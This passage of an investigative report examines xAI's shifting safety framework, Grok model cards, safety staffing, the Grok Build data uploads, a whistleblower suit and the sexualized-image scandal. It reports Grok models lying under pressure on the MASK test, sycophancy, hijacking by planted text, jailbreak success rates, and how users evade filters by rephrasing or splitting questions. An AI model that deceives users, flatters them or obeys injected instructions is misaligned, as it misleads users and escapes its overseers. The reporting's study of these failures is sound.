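The framework does not specify who decides when a model has passed a limit. In the draft, xAI planned a "risk owner" for each of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The August version mentions risk owners but does not identify them, their areas or any power to stop a release. xAI also cut a sentence that called safeguards adequate "only if" test results stayed within the limits. It kept one that allows a release when the expected benefits outweigh the risk that a test has identified. It also weakened the emergency steps. In the draft, xAI "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat, but in the August version it "may" do so if it decides that this is warranted.

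xAI also wrote that it had assessed its models in real-world settings and that they did "not exhibit high levels of concerning propensities". Six weeks earlier, @grok had praised Hitler in public. The propensities xAI had in mind were deception and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. That hardly helps, because xAI's own post-mortem had blamed @grok's behavior partly on its reinforcing whatever users in a thread already believed.

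### If a safeguard fails once in twenty

A safeguard that meets a limit of 1 failure in 20 requests can still fail for a user who asks repeatedly. If it fails on exactly 5% of requests, and each request is independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 14 requests is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. Fourteen is the smallest number of requests that makes a failure more likely than not.

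The requests probably aren't independent. A filter tends to treat similar text alike, so if it blocks a question about growing some pathogen, it will probably block the same question the next 13 times. In the extreme case, a filter always catches 95% of topics and never catches the other 5%. A user who picks one topic at random then has a 5% chance of success, however many times they ask about it. But a determined user whose question fails will change languages, split the question into harmless-looking parts, or copy a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safeguards) that has already worked for someone else, so their later attempts may be more likely to succeed than their first.

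xAI's figures for Grok 4.1 show how much such tricks can matter. Its filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests, but 20% when the request also contained a prompt injection, xAI reported. At 20%, four independent attempts give a 59% chance of at least one miss. The framework doesn't specify whether the 1-in-20 limit covers requests written to defeat the filter. On the other hand, a request that gets past the filter still reaches a model trained to refuse it, so the share that Grok actually answered was presumably lower.

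One answer isn't enough to build a weapon. If a project needs answers to five different restricted questions, and the user tries each one once, the chance of getting all five is about 3 in 10 million. With 14 attempts at each question, it rises to 3.5%. Much therefore depends on whether xAI notices repeated attempts. The framework allows xAI to suspend accounts involved in a dangerous event, but it sets no number of blocked requests that would require the company to investigate an account.

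### MASK and the limit on lying

MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, tests whether a model states what it believes. Hendrycks is one of its authors. The tester puts each of the 1,000 questions to the model under two conditions.

The test prompt gives the model a reason to lie. For example, it might make the model the publicist for a toy company and then have a parent ask whether the company has recalled a toy. The tester also asks the model neutrally whether the recall happened. Consistent answers to the neutral question count as the model's belief, and the model has lied if its answer as publicist contradicts that belief. The score is the share of questions on which the model lies. By this definition, a model can't lie about a question if it has no stable belief about it, so a less knowledgeable model can get a better score.

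| Model | Date of card | Lies | Version of the test | Published limit at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Original | Under 50% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | Original | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 46% | Original | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 49% | Original | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | Modified by xAI | Under 50% |
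| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% | "MASK-Rectified" | None |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | "MASK-Rectified" | None |

xAI went over the limit within a week of publishing it. Grok Code Fast 1, a small model for programmers, lied on 71.9% of the questions, as Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, pointed out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI gave two reasons for releasing it anyway: the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4, and few people would use it as a general assistant. Both are sensible things to consider. But as Stein-Perlman noted, the limit had no exception for weak models or for coding models. xAI could have written one in beforehand. Instead it explained the limit away after seeing the result, which is what a published limit should prevent.

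Grok 4.1 passed by one percentage point. On 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 1.6 points, so the test could not reliably distinguish Grok 4.1 from a model that fails.

Stein-Perlman's larger objection was that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". A model could try to escape human control even if it tells parents the truth about recalled toys, and lying when playing a publicist may not make it dangerous. He is right that passing is very weak evidence about loss of control, though honesty under pressure still matters to users. xAI had not replied when he republished his criticism a week later.

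xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that the company relied mainly on a line in the system prompt telling Grok 4 to be honest, so the 43% score applies only to the model with that prompt. xAI instead trained Grok 4.1 to be honest and reported that this reduced lying, but the model's final scores were worse than Grok 4's.

The later improvement is hard to interpret because xAI kept changing the test. It did not explain how it had modified MASK for Grok 4.20. For Grok 4.5, it stopped counting answers as lies when the model was obviously playing a role and knew it, according to a footnote in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026). That is fair in principle, since speaking in character isn't lying. But MASK often applies pressure by giving the model a role, like the publicist's, so the change could remove much of what the test measures. xAI didn't publish a score for Grok 4.5 under the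 old grading. The fall from 27% to 0.67% may reflect a more honest model, an easier test, or both.

### Revisions written for California and Brussels

xAI (2025) reissued the document as the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* on December 30, two days before California's SB 53 took effect. Under that law, a large AI developer must do the following:

- Publish a safety framework and follow it.
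- Publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.
- Publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release, including a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks.
- Tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

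The December version kept both numerical limits and adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The definition covers models that evade their developer's control as well as models that help with weapons. xAI added reviews before public release, checks before wide internal use, and regular audits. The risk owners were to carry out the audits, so the people responsible for reducing a risk would also judge whether the company had done what it promised.

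From January 2026, SB 53 meant that xAI could break the law by releasing a model that failed either of the two limits, such as one that scored 50% on MASK. Before then, the release would only have broken the company's own promise.

xAI (2026) published another version under the same title on June 30, which presumably replaced the December one. It does not mention MASK, and neither numerical limit survives. Much of its wording comes from the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It covers the code's four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

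Parts of the latest framework are stronger than the earlier versions. xAI now commits to release a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, and it has dropped the clause about benefits outweighing risks. It also promises a full assessment at least once a year. It now plans its security against insiders and state-sponsored thieves, whereas the earlier versions aimed only to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing its models. In December xAI thought its models were too weak at hacking to need special protection, but by June it wrote that such models could already give attackers meaningful help.

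But "acceptable" now depends on an "overall judgment based on all the available evidence", and xAI names no person or committee to make it. The framework refers to risk tiers and thresholds without stating any. A regulator could easily have checked a 50% limit against a model card, but proving that a company wrongly judged a risk acceptable would take experts, internal documents and probably a lawsuit. SB 53 perversely gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since it obliges them to follow whatever they write.

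Two weeks after the June revision, SpaceXAI reflected the change in Grok 4.5's model card, describing the model's MASK score as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". Outsiders cannot check SpaceXAI's conclusion that Grok 4.6 stayed below the framework's limits on dual-use knowledge, because no published version contains final limits for it. The only published figures are the draft's examples, and Grok 4.6's score on the virology test is more than four times the 15% given there. xAI may well have other, private limits.

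xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the EU code in July 2025 but declined the chapters on transparency and copyright. A company that signs this chapter must define risk tiers, assign responsibility for managing the risks, report serious incidents, and give the EU's AI Office its framework and a report on each model. The AI Office should see more than the public, because the company has to publish only summaries, and only where they are needed to reduce the risks. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose AI models in August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

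The dates suggest that xAI has responded more to regulation than to its own deadline, which it missed by months. The August 2025 framework came less than three weeks after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, the December version two days before SB 53 took effect, and the June version about a month before the start of the Commission's power to fine.

### The model cards since Grok 4

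xAI has become much quicker at publishing model cards, though not consistently.

| Model | Release | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, six weeks later |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | August 26, around release |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | September 19, around release |
| Grok 4.1 | November 17, 2025 | Same day |
| Grok 4.20 | In use by March 2026 | April 7 |
| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | None located |
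| Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | July 14, six days later |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | Same day, corrected August 17 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 21, 2026 | None located |

The delay with Grok 4.5 was short, but it matters because SB 53 by then required a report no later than release. Axios reported the launch on July 8, and Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, noted that the model came with no safety documentation. xAI could have put the required information somewhere other than a card, so the gap doesn't prove a violation, but the attorney general might ask about it.

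In the Grok 4.1 model card, xAI disclosed that it had mistakenly tested earlier models' refusals only in English, although it had described those tests as covering six languages. When tested in all six, Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% of harmful requests, depending on the mode, compared with a reported zero for Grok 4. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* highlighted the card's finding that the model gave in to users' wrong suggestions about 20% of the time, up from 7%. Six weeks later, xAI repeated in its December framework the claim that its models showed no high levels of concerning propensities.

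Grok 4.20 reversed that rise but did badly on two public tests of how models behave as agents. AgentHarm measures how often a model carries out malicious tasks such as fraud or harassment, and AgentDojo measures how often planted text hijacks a model while it uses tools. Grok 4 completed 14% of the harmful tasks and was hijacked in 2% of attempts. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gave 17% and 27% for the coding model. xAI reported 30% and 33% for Grok 4.20 but concluded that the model did not pose significantly more risk than earlier ones. The Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards include neither test, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI fixed the problem.

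For the Grok 4.20 model card, xAI used an automated tool to generate scenarios in which Grok might misbehave. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 complied in 32% of cases, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI called this a side effect of better obedience to system prompts. The new model was also less likely to act against an operator who was doing something monstrous, such as deliberately flooding a village. Most safety researchers would welcome that, because a model that acts against its operator on its own initiative is dangerous even when it is trying to prevent harm. But the results also give people less reason than before to rely on Grok itself to resist a bad instruction from xAI.

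By xAI's own measurements, its newer models are very good at refusing harmful requests. Grok 4.6 complied with 0.04% of standard jailbreaks, down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5, and refused every dangerous request in xAI's biology and chemistry sets. It did worse than Grok 4.5 on StrongREJECT, a public set of jailbreak tests, complying with 3.9% compared with 1.5%. In HackerBench, a set of hacking tasks, it complied with 6.9% of the requests it should have refused, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 35.7%. SpaceXAI also gave unnamed outside evaluators a version of the model without restrictions, and reported that they confirmed the company's results on hacking ability.

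Deutscher reported that xAI announced record results for Grok 4.7 on HackerBench and on LatchBio, which tests whether models block malicious biology research. HackerBench is xAI's own test, so a record on it is weaker evidence than a good score on a public test.

### Grades and tests from outside

Several groups grade AI companies on their safety practices, and xAI has generally come near the bottom among the large American developers. A Future of Life Institute panel of experts gives letter grades in six areas, based on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's Summer 2025 index found no major company was dealing adequately with the risks of advanced AI. xAI got a D overall, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. Neither grade had changed in the December 2025 edition, which came out after xAI had published its framework and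 several cards.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores how well companies identify, measure, reduce and govern risks. In July 2025 it gave xAI 18%, up from zero in October 2024. No company scored higher than Anthropic's 35%. In its December 2025 index, which checks 100 kinds of disclosure, Stanford CRFM gave xAI 14 points, tied for the lowest score. These grades mostly measure what a company writes down and makes public, so a careless company with a well-written policy might score higher than a careful one that kept everything secret.

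Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested the Grok product through the phone app, the website and the @grok account, and rated the overall risk "Unacceptable". The nonprofit's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) cited poor age verification, failing content moderation and safety failures in the chatbot's behavior. Readers could not have predicted these findings from xAI's model cards, because most of the tests in them put requests to the language model. Those tests don't check whether a thirteen-year-old can get into the app or what the image generator will draw.

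In May 2026, two former OpenAI employees, Steven Adler and Page Hedley, and several nonprofits signed a letter to prospective SpaceX investors. Hedley told WIRED that xAI had the worst safety practices "nearly across the board" among the leading developers. The signers criticized xAI for not matching its rivals in publishing detailed plans for the risk of cyberattacks, and said it should publish a safety and governance plan if it kept building frontier models. They also credited xAI with recent improvements, including wider government testing before release. SpaceX and xAI did not immediately respond to WIRED's questions. The framework xAI published in June has a section on cyberattacks but still does not identify anyone who can stop a release.

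## Safety staff, release decisions and dissent inside the company

xAI's framework doesn't identify anyone who can stop a release, so the best evidence of who has that power is what happened to the people who did safety work there. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from former employees, several of whom are anonymous and one of whom is suing the company.

### A team of two or three

Jimmy Ba, one of the eleven researchers who founded xAI with Musk, led both research and safety until February 2026, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026). This gave safety a senior representative, but it also meant that the executive who decided whether a bad test result should delay a model would have to answer for the delay.

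Ba had few people for the safety half of the job. Two people told the Washington Post reporters Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, that the team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, had two or three members for most of 2025. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams. In 2025 xAI released at least five models and rewrote its safety framework twice. Three people could hardly have tested and documented all of that well, so some documents may have been late or missing more because xAI chose to keep the team small than because it chose to skip the work.

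X had its own safety teams, and a few senior staff at xAI oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behavior. Three of these senior staff announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* identifies them as Vincent Stark, head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety in post-training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behavior. None of them gave a reason in public. Within weeks, Grok was producing huge numbers of sexualized images of real people, a danger that staff at X had warned about. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that X's safety teams had also struggled to find out which team at xAI to take a concern to.

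After the images scandal, xAI began hiring for safety again. One advertisement, *Manager, Safety Operations*, is for someone to lead the analysts who train Grok to enforce the company's terms of service and who act on content that breaks them. The advertisement mentions "minimizing existential risks", but these duties mostly concern products already in use rather than deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release.

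xAI does not appear to have named a new head of AI safety since Ba left. In June 2026 it did appoint Jack Garabedian to run the team of several hundred people who train Grok in subjects such as finance and science, according to Daily Tribune's *xAI shakes up Grok leadership* (2026). Garabedian came from SpaceX's Starlink business, where he had worked on customer operations and on deployments in Ukraine. Human trainers help set a model's habits, so his job affects safety whatever its title. SpaceX has also agreed, under a White House accord, to form an internal safety team by the end of December 2026.

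Outside advisers have had even less authority. Dan Hendrycks, who vouched for Grok 4's unpublished safety tests in July 2025, could warn xAI about a model but could not block its release. Musk also decides whose advice to take. In February 2026 he wrote that the philosopher William MacAskill had offered to help write a constitution, or statement of principles, for Grok. In a post that Zvi quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Musk dismissed MacAskill as a hypocrite for warning about falling birth rates while having no children.

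### Two former employees, and Musk's reply

A few days after Ba announced his exit, The Verge published the accounts of two anonymous former employees. The first, who had left earlier that year and feared retaliation, said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." By his account, the company had let its safety team go and did little to review its models beyond basic filters for things like child sexual abuse material. The second said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that to Musk "safety means censorship, in a sense". In *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company’s Carelessness*, Tangermann also quotes the second employee on working there: "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants."

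These are only two sources, and both had just left the company and were probably unhappy. "Zero safety whatsoever" is an exaggeration, since the first source acknowledged the filters and xAI had published refusal tests for Grok 4.1 three months earlier. But the Washington Post's figures for the size of the safety team support their account, and the new organization chart that Musk posted on X did not mention a safety team. Musk gave a different reason for some of the departures, calling them part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

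When Zvi posted some of the quotes on X, Musk replied without disputing that the team was gone. He wrote that "Everyone's job is safety" and that it was not "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that Tesla and SpaceX make the safest car and the safest rocket, and that neither company has a safety team.

This is partly reasonable. Engineers can start to treat safety as another department's problem, and a department that can't stop anything mostly reassures outsiders. But Musk controlled xAI for as long as it had a safety team, so if the team had no power, he could have given it some.

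### Comparing a chatbot with a car or a rocket

Musk's description of his other companies is wrong, at least for SpaceX, which has a flight safety team and a mission assurance team, as Zvi pointed out. Zvi also cited Tesla's Environmental, Health & Safety team, but teams with that name usually protect workers and the surroundings of a factory, so it is a weaker counterexample. (He disputed the claim about the safest car by asking four chatbots, which doesn't settle much.)

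Even if Musk were right about the teams, Tesla and SpaceX face checks by people he can't fire. These are the main ones in the United States:

| | Car | Rocket | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | The maker certifies that the car meets federal standards | The company needs a launch license, and NASA must also certify a craft that carries its astronauts | No license; California requires large developers to publish a report |
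| Who can check | The government buys cars and tests them | Government engineers review the company's risk calculations | The company, outside testers it chooses, and government testers by agreement |
| After a failure | The regulator can order a recall | The regulator can keep the rocket on the ground during an investigation | The company normally decides whether to withdraw the model |

No American official approves a new Tesla before it goes on sale, and the same is true of a new chatbot. But cars have to meet standards set in advance, and a regulator can force a recall over the maker's objection. Rockets face stricter control. To get a license, SpaceX normally has to show that the expected number of public casualties is no more than 1 in 10,000 per launch. xAI's current framework has no such limit, and the company doesn't need anyone outside it to accept its safety conclusions.

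SpaceX's treatment of its workers is less flattering than its record of reliable rockets. In 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries there, including amputations and one death, according to its later article *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026). The original investigation, *At SpaceX, worker injuries soar in Elon Musk's rush to Mars*, reported that the worker who died, Lonnie LeBlanc, fell from a truck in 2014, and that regulators cited SpaceX for "serious" lapses. Some employees blamed a lax safety culture. SpaceX did not comment then, but it has defended its record in court filings and elsewhere.

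By July 2026 Musk himself was proposing that rival AI companies examine one another's most advanced models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). A reviewer at OpenAI would have an obvious commercial interest in delaying Grok but, unlike xAI's staff, would not work for Musk.

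### How releases and changes get approved

On paper, xAI has reviewed its models before public release since at least December 2025, though it doesn't name the reviewers. The second of The Verge's sources said that engineers immediately "push to prod", meaning they put changes straight into the live product, and that for a long time no human reviewed those changes. His account fits what happened in February 2025, when one employee added the prompt line protecting Musk and Trump without asking anyone. He left around the time the December framework took effect, so his account may not describe xAI's practice since then.

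Musk also gives instructions directly to xAI's engineers. The writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with him, told Siddiqui and colleagues that he often showed her his messages telling engineers to make Grok "more 'based'". She was in a custody fight with him, so she is not a neutral witness, but her account is believable because Musk publicly told X users that he would fix a particular answer by morning. If an engineer acts on such a message at once, nobody can first test whether the edit that makes Grok blunter about politics also makes it more willing to abuse people.

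In February 2026 Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he likes "skip-level" meetings, where he hears from the people below his managers instead of the managers. He said he doesn't allow attendees to prepare, and that he sets deadlines he expects to miss about half the time.

The meetings could help safety, because an engineer whose manager is hiding a problem can tell the one person who can overrule that manager. The deadlines probably harm it. A schedule with an even chance of slipping has no slack, so another week of tests will usually make the model late.

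### The Grok Build uploads

In July 2026 a security researcher found a serious fault in the original Grok Build, xAI's tool for programmers. (SpaceX has since given the same name to Cursor, its other coding tool, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.) A tool like this has to send some code to the company because the language model runs on the company's computers. If a programmer asks it to repair one function, it opens the relevant files and sends their contents to the model.

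Grok Build also sent the whole repository, meaning a project's files and the history of changes to them, to storage that xAI runs on Google's cloud. The researcher, who publishes as cereblab, found this second channel by recording the traffic from version 0.2.93. On a 12-gigabyte repository that the model never read, the tool sent about 192 kilobytes to the model and 5.10 gigabytes, roughly 27,800 times as much, to storage, according to The Hacker News' *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (2026). From one captured upload, the researcher recovered a file that the tool had instructions not to open. xAI had marketed Grok Build as not transmitting code, according to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*.

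Grok Build also uploaded each project's history, which can include passwords that programmers saved by mistake and later deleted. Willison (2026) recounts in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* that one user who ran the tool in a home directory reported seeing it upload a password database, private documents, photos and the keys for logging in to other machines.

A simple check would have caught this before release: give the tool a small task and measure how much data leaves the computer. No test in a model card would have caught it, because the language model was working normally and the fault was in the software around it. Either nobody at xAI ran that check before release, or someone did and thought the result acceptable. The second is quite possible, because The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* quotes findings that the storage area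 was named "grok-code-session-traces", which suggests that somebody built it on purpose to keep records of coding sessions.

xAI fixed the problem quickly. The uploads appeared to stop shortly after the findings came out, without users installing an update, so the company had probably turned them off from its own servers, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Musk promised that all the data uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted", and xAI published the tool's code. His control was useful here, since he could order the deletion without persuading a committee that might have wanted to keep the data.

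The Hacker News (2026) reported that a separate analysis of version 0.2.99 had found the upload code still in the program, disabled by a setting on xAI's servers. xAI could therefore restart the uploads without users installing anything. Users still had to replace any password or key the tool might have sent, and they had only Musk's word that xAI had deleted its copies. The company had not explained why it uploaded whole repositories by default, how long it kept them or how many people it affected.

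### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024, sued the company and SpaceX on June 9, 2026, three days before SpaceX's shares began trading. The case is number 26CV495445 in Santa Clara County Superior Court, California, according to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, by the law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw. The following account is Kim's, as journalists reported it from his complaint.

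Kim alleges that he repeatedly warned xAI's leaders that Grok could stir up discrimination and help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. According to the complaint, neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". After @grok praised Hitler in July 2025, Kim worked on reassessing the model's political bias and tendency to discriminate.

Kim's complaint is mostly about his supervisor, Jimmy Ba. Kim alleges that in August 2025 Ba misdescribed a coding model, Grok Code 1, to avoid tests required by European law, and said he would rather release an unsafe model than an ineffective one. Musk eventually had to step in. At another point, Kim says, Ba told him that AI would kill everyone anyway. Kim planned to present his safety findings to company leaders in the week of September 15, 2025. According to *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки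 Grok* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting, Kim alleges that Ba called him to a meeting first and told him they should part ways, without giving an adequate reason.

Grok Code 1 is presumably Grok Code Fast 1, which exceeded xAI's own limit on lying that same month. xAI published the score, so it didn't hide everything that was wrong with the model. But Kim's allegation is about what xAI told European officials, which the public model card does not show.

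Kim's complaint alleges that Musk told xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and it blames Ba for ignoring him. The Verge's second source blamed Musk. Both could be right about different periods, since Kim left in September 2025 and the source left several months later. Kim also has a legal reason to give this account, because his firing looks worse if he was doing what the owner had asked. In either account, safety at xAI depended on what Musk wanted and whether he was paying attention. If Kim is right, the skip-level meetings were also unreliable, because a manager could fire an engineer before the engineer reached more senior people.

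California law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, which helps explain why the complaint connects Grok's risks to rules on consumer protection, unfair business practices and weapons. An engineer who warned only that a legal release was dangerous would have had a weaker case in 2025. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, after Kim had lost his job, also protects employees who handle catastrophic risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public.

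Kim is asking for compensation, punitive damages and a declaration that the companies broke the law. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026. The week before he sued, the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, announced that Kim was its new president. The job gives him a reason to want to be known as someone who spoke up, but it also suggests that a nonprofit whose director knows xAI well takes him seriously.

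### Who is left to disagree

*Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that only two of Musk's eleven co-founders were still at xAI in mid-March 2026, and that Musk acknowledged the company "wasn't built right" and said he was rebuilding it. Both had left by the end of the month. The sale to SpaceX gave people with xAI shares a good moment to leave, some used the money to start companies, and Ba thanked Musk when he left, so most of these exits can't be read as protests.

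The co-founders' departure still changed who could argue with Musk. A co-founder has money, a reputation and skills that are hard to replace, and so has less to lose than a manager who has spent years rising through SpaceX. But the co-founders weren't a dependable check on safety. If Kim's account is true, Ba used his independence to resist Musk's orders to test more.

xAI's staff now work for a parent company with its own history of firing critics. In June 2022 a group of SpaceX engineers circulated an open letter that called Musk's behavior on Twitter an embarrassment and asked executives to distance the company from it. SpaceX fired four of them the next day and four more within weeks. The eight allege that Musk personally ordered this, and no court has yet tested the claim. On November 10, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that they can sue in open court even though all of them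 had signed agreements to use private arbitration, as IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks* reported. The ruling relies on a 2022 law about sexual harassment and assault. An xAI engineer who had signed a similar agreement and was fired for warning about Grok's help with weapons couldn't use that law, and the public might never hear the evidence.

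## Sexualized images and the decision to loosen limits

Between late December 2025 and early January 2026, @grok posted millions of sexualized images on X. Many were photos of real women, often altered without their consent, and some appeared to show children. xAI had blamed @grok's earlier failures on stray lines of text, but no rogue edit explains these images. The account worked as xAI had built it to, editing photos when users asked and posting the results publicly. However, Virginia, which is suing over the images, alleges that Grok's standing instructions were too permissive about sexual content, according to Anews' *Grok child sexual abuse scandal* (2026). If so, those instructions were consistent with choices about training and features that xAI had been making for months.

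### How xAI came to allow sexual material

Siddiqui and colleagues reported that in the spring of 2025, weeks before Musk left his government job, xAI sent the staff who label and rate Grok's output a waiver asking them to accept that they would work with sexual, violent and other disturbing content. xAI had earlier told several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it. That rule had changed by the summer, and one person who worked on the image generator recalled hearing that it was now fine to label AI-made nudes.

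That person had often seen requests to undress someone since the spring and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. The figure is one worker's guess, but the account means people inside xAI could see the problem at least six months before it became a scandal.

Musk was at xAI's offices constantly in this period. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that he repeatedly promoted a measure called "user active seconds" in meetings, meaning the time people spend conversing with Grok. A 30-second answer to a tax question adds 30 to the total, and an hour of flirting with a chatbot adds 3,600. A team judged on that total has a good reason to build a chatbot that flirts, even without orders to do so.

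xAI did build one. Within weeks of Musk's return it released Ani, an anime-style companion character. Ani's instructions, which the Washington Post obtained from the Grok website's code, made the character sexually forward, possessive and "EXTREMELY JEALOUS". The instructions for another companion called for a connection that would leave people "wanting more right now". These were system prompts too, but nobody at xAI called them unauthorized.

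Grok Imagine, the image and video generator that xAI launched that summer, came with a "Spicy" mode for sexual content. Musk promoted it in August, posting that such a mode had helped earlier technologies like VHS succeed, according to Gold's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*. Virginia and Oregon allege that Spicy mode could turn a stranger's photo into a nude, which VHS could not do, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*.

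### Warnings before December

On August 15, 2025, fifteen groups led by the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked law enforcement offices to investigate Grok Imagine. In September, Business Insider published interviews with more than 30 current and former xAI workers. Twelve of them said they had seen large amounts of explicit content in their work, including users' requests for sexual images of children, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025).

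Safety teams at X repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the company's AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. They also had a technical reason to worry, because X typically found child sexual abuse material by comparing images with a database of known illegal ones, and this method would miss newly generated images. Gold's sources also said that X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted. In November, X laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety.

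An anonymous source told Gold that at a meeting with xAI staff in the weeks before the images spread, Musk "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok Imagine. A second anonymous source said staff had consistently raised concerns about Grok's inappropriate content, including with Musk. New Mexico's lawsuit of December 1, 2026, which names Musk as a defendant, also alleges that employees, testers and users gave repeated warnings, according to Anews' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026).

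Each claim has only one source, which is weak evidence, though both fit what Musk has said publicly about censorship. Neither shows that he approved letting @grok sexualize real people's photos, but they suggest that he had heard the objections and was pushing for looser limits.

### Public image editing on X

The Consumer Federation of America noted that Grok Imagine began in a separate app, with some obstacles to using photos of real people. In December 2025, xAI added image editing to X, free up to a daily limit. @grok could now alter a posted photo and publish the result as a reply, visible to the person in the photo and everyone else in the thread.

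This made the abuse easier to commit and much easier to copy, because every reply showed other users what @grok would do. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, found that the trend may have begun with adult performers requesting sexualized pictures of themselves for marketing. Almost immediately, other users made similar requests about women who did not appear to have consented.

xAI could have put better safeguards in place first. Steven Adler, one of the former OpenAI employees who later wrote to SpaceX's investors, told Gold that a company can scan an image for a child and make the AI more cautious if it finds one. He acknowledged the costs: slower replies, more computing, and some refusals of harmless requests. Refusals of that last kind are presumably what Musk means by over-censoring, which, according to Gold's first source, had bothered him "for a long time".

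### Musk's posts while the images spread

On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that @grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. The trend had already started, and the new feature might have spread quickly over the holidays anyway, so one can't attribute the whole increase to Musk. But he owned the company, and he treated the feature as a joke in his posts.

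A user complained on January 1 that the feature did not properly protect children. An xAI employee thanked the user and said the team was "looking into further tightening" its safeguards. Many people then quoted an apology from Grok, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) pointed out that Grok had written it only because a user asked it to. xAI itself had issued no statement.

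Musk directed his first warning, on January 3, at users, writing that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". He also kept posting about Grok's growth. On January 6, X's head of product wrote that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, without mentioning the images. Worldwide downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from January 1 to 19 than in the same part of December, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower. Some of the people who downloaded it had probably just heard about the scandal, but in the short run it didn't hurt the numbers Musk was watching.

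### How many images there were

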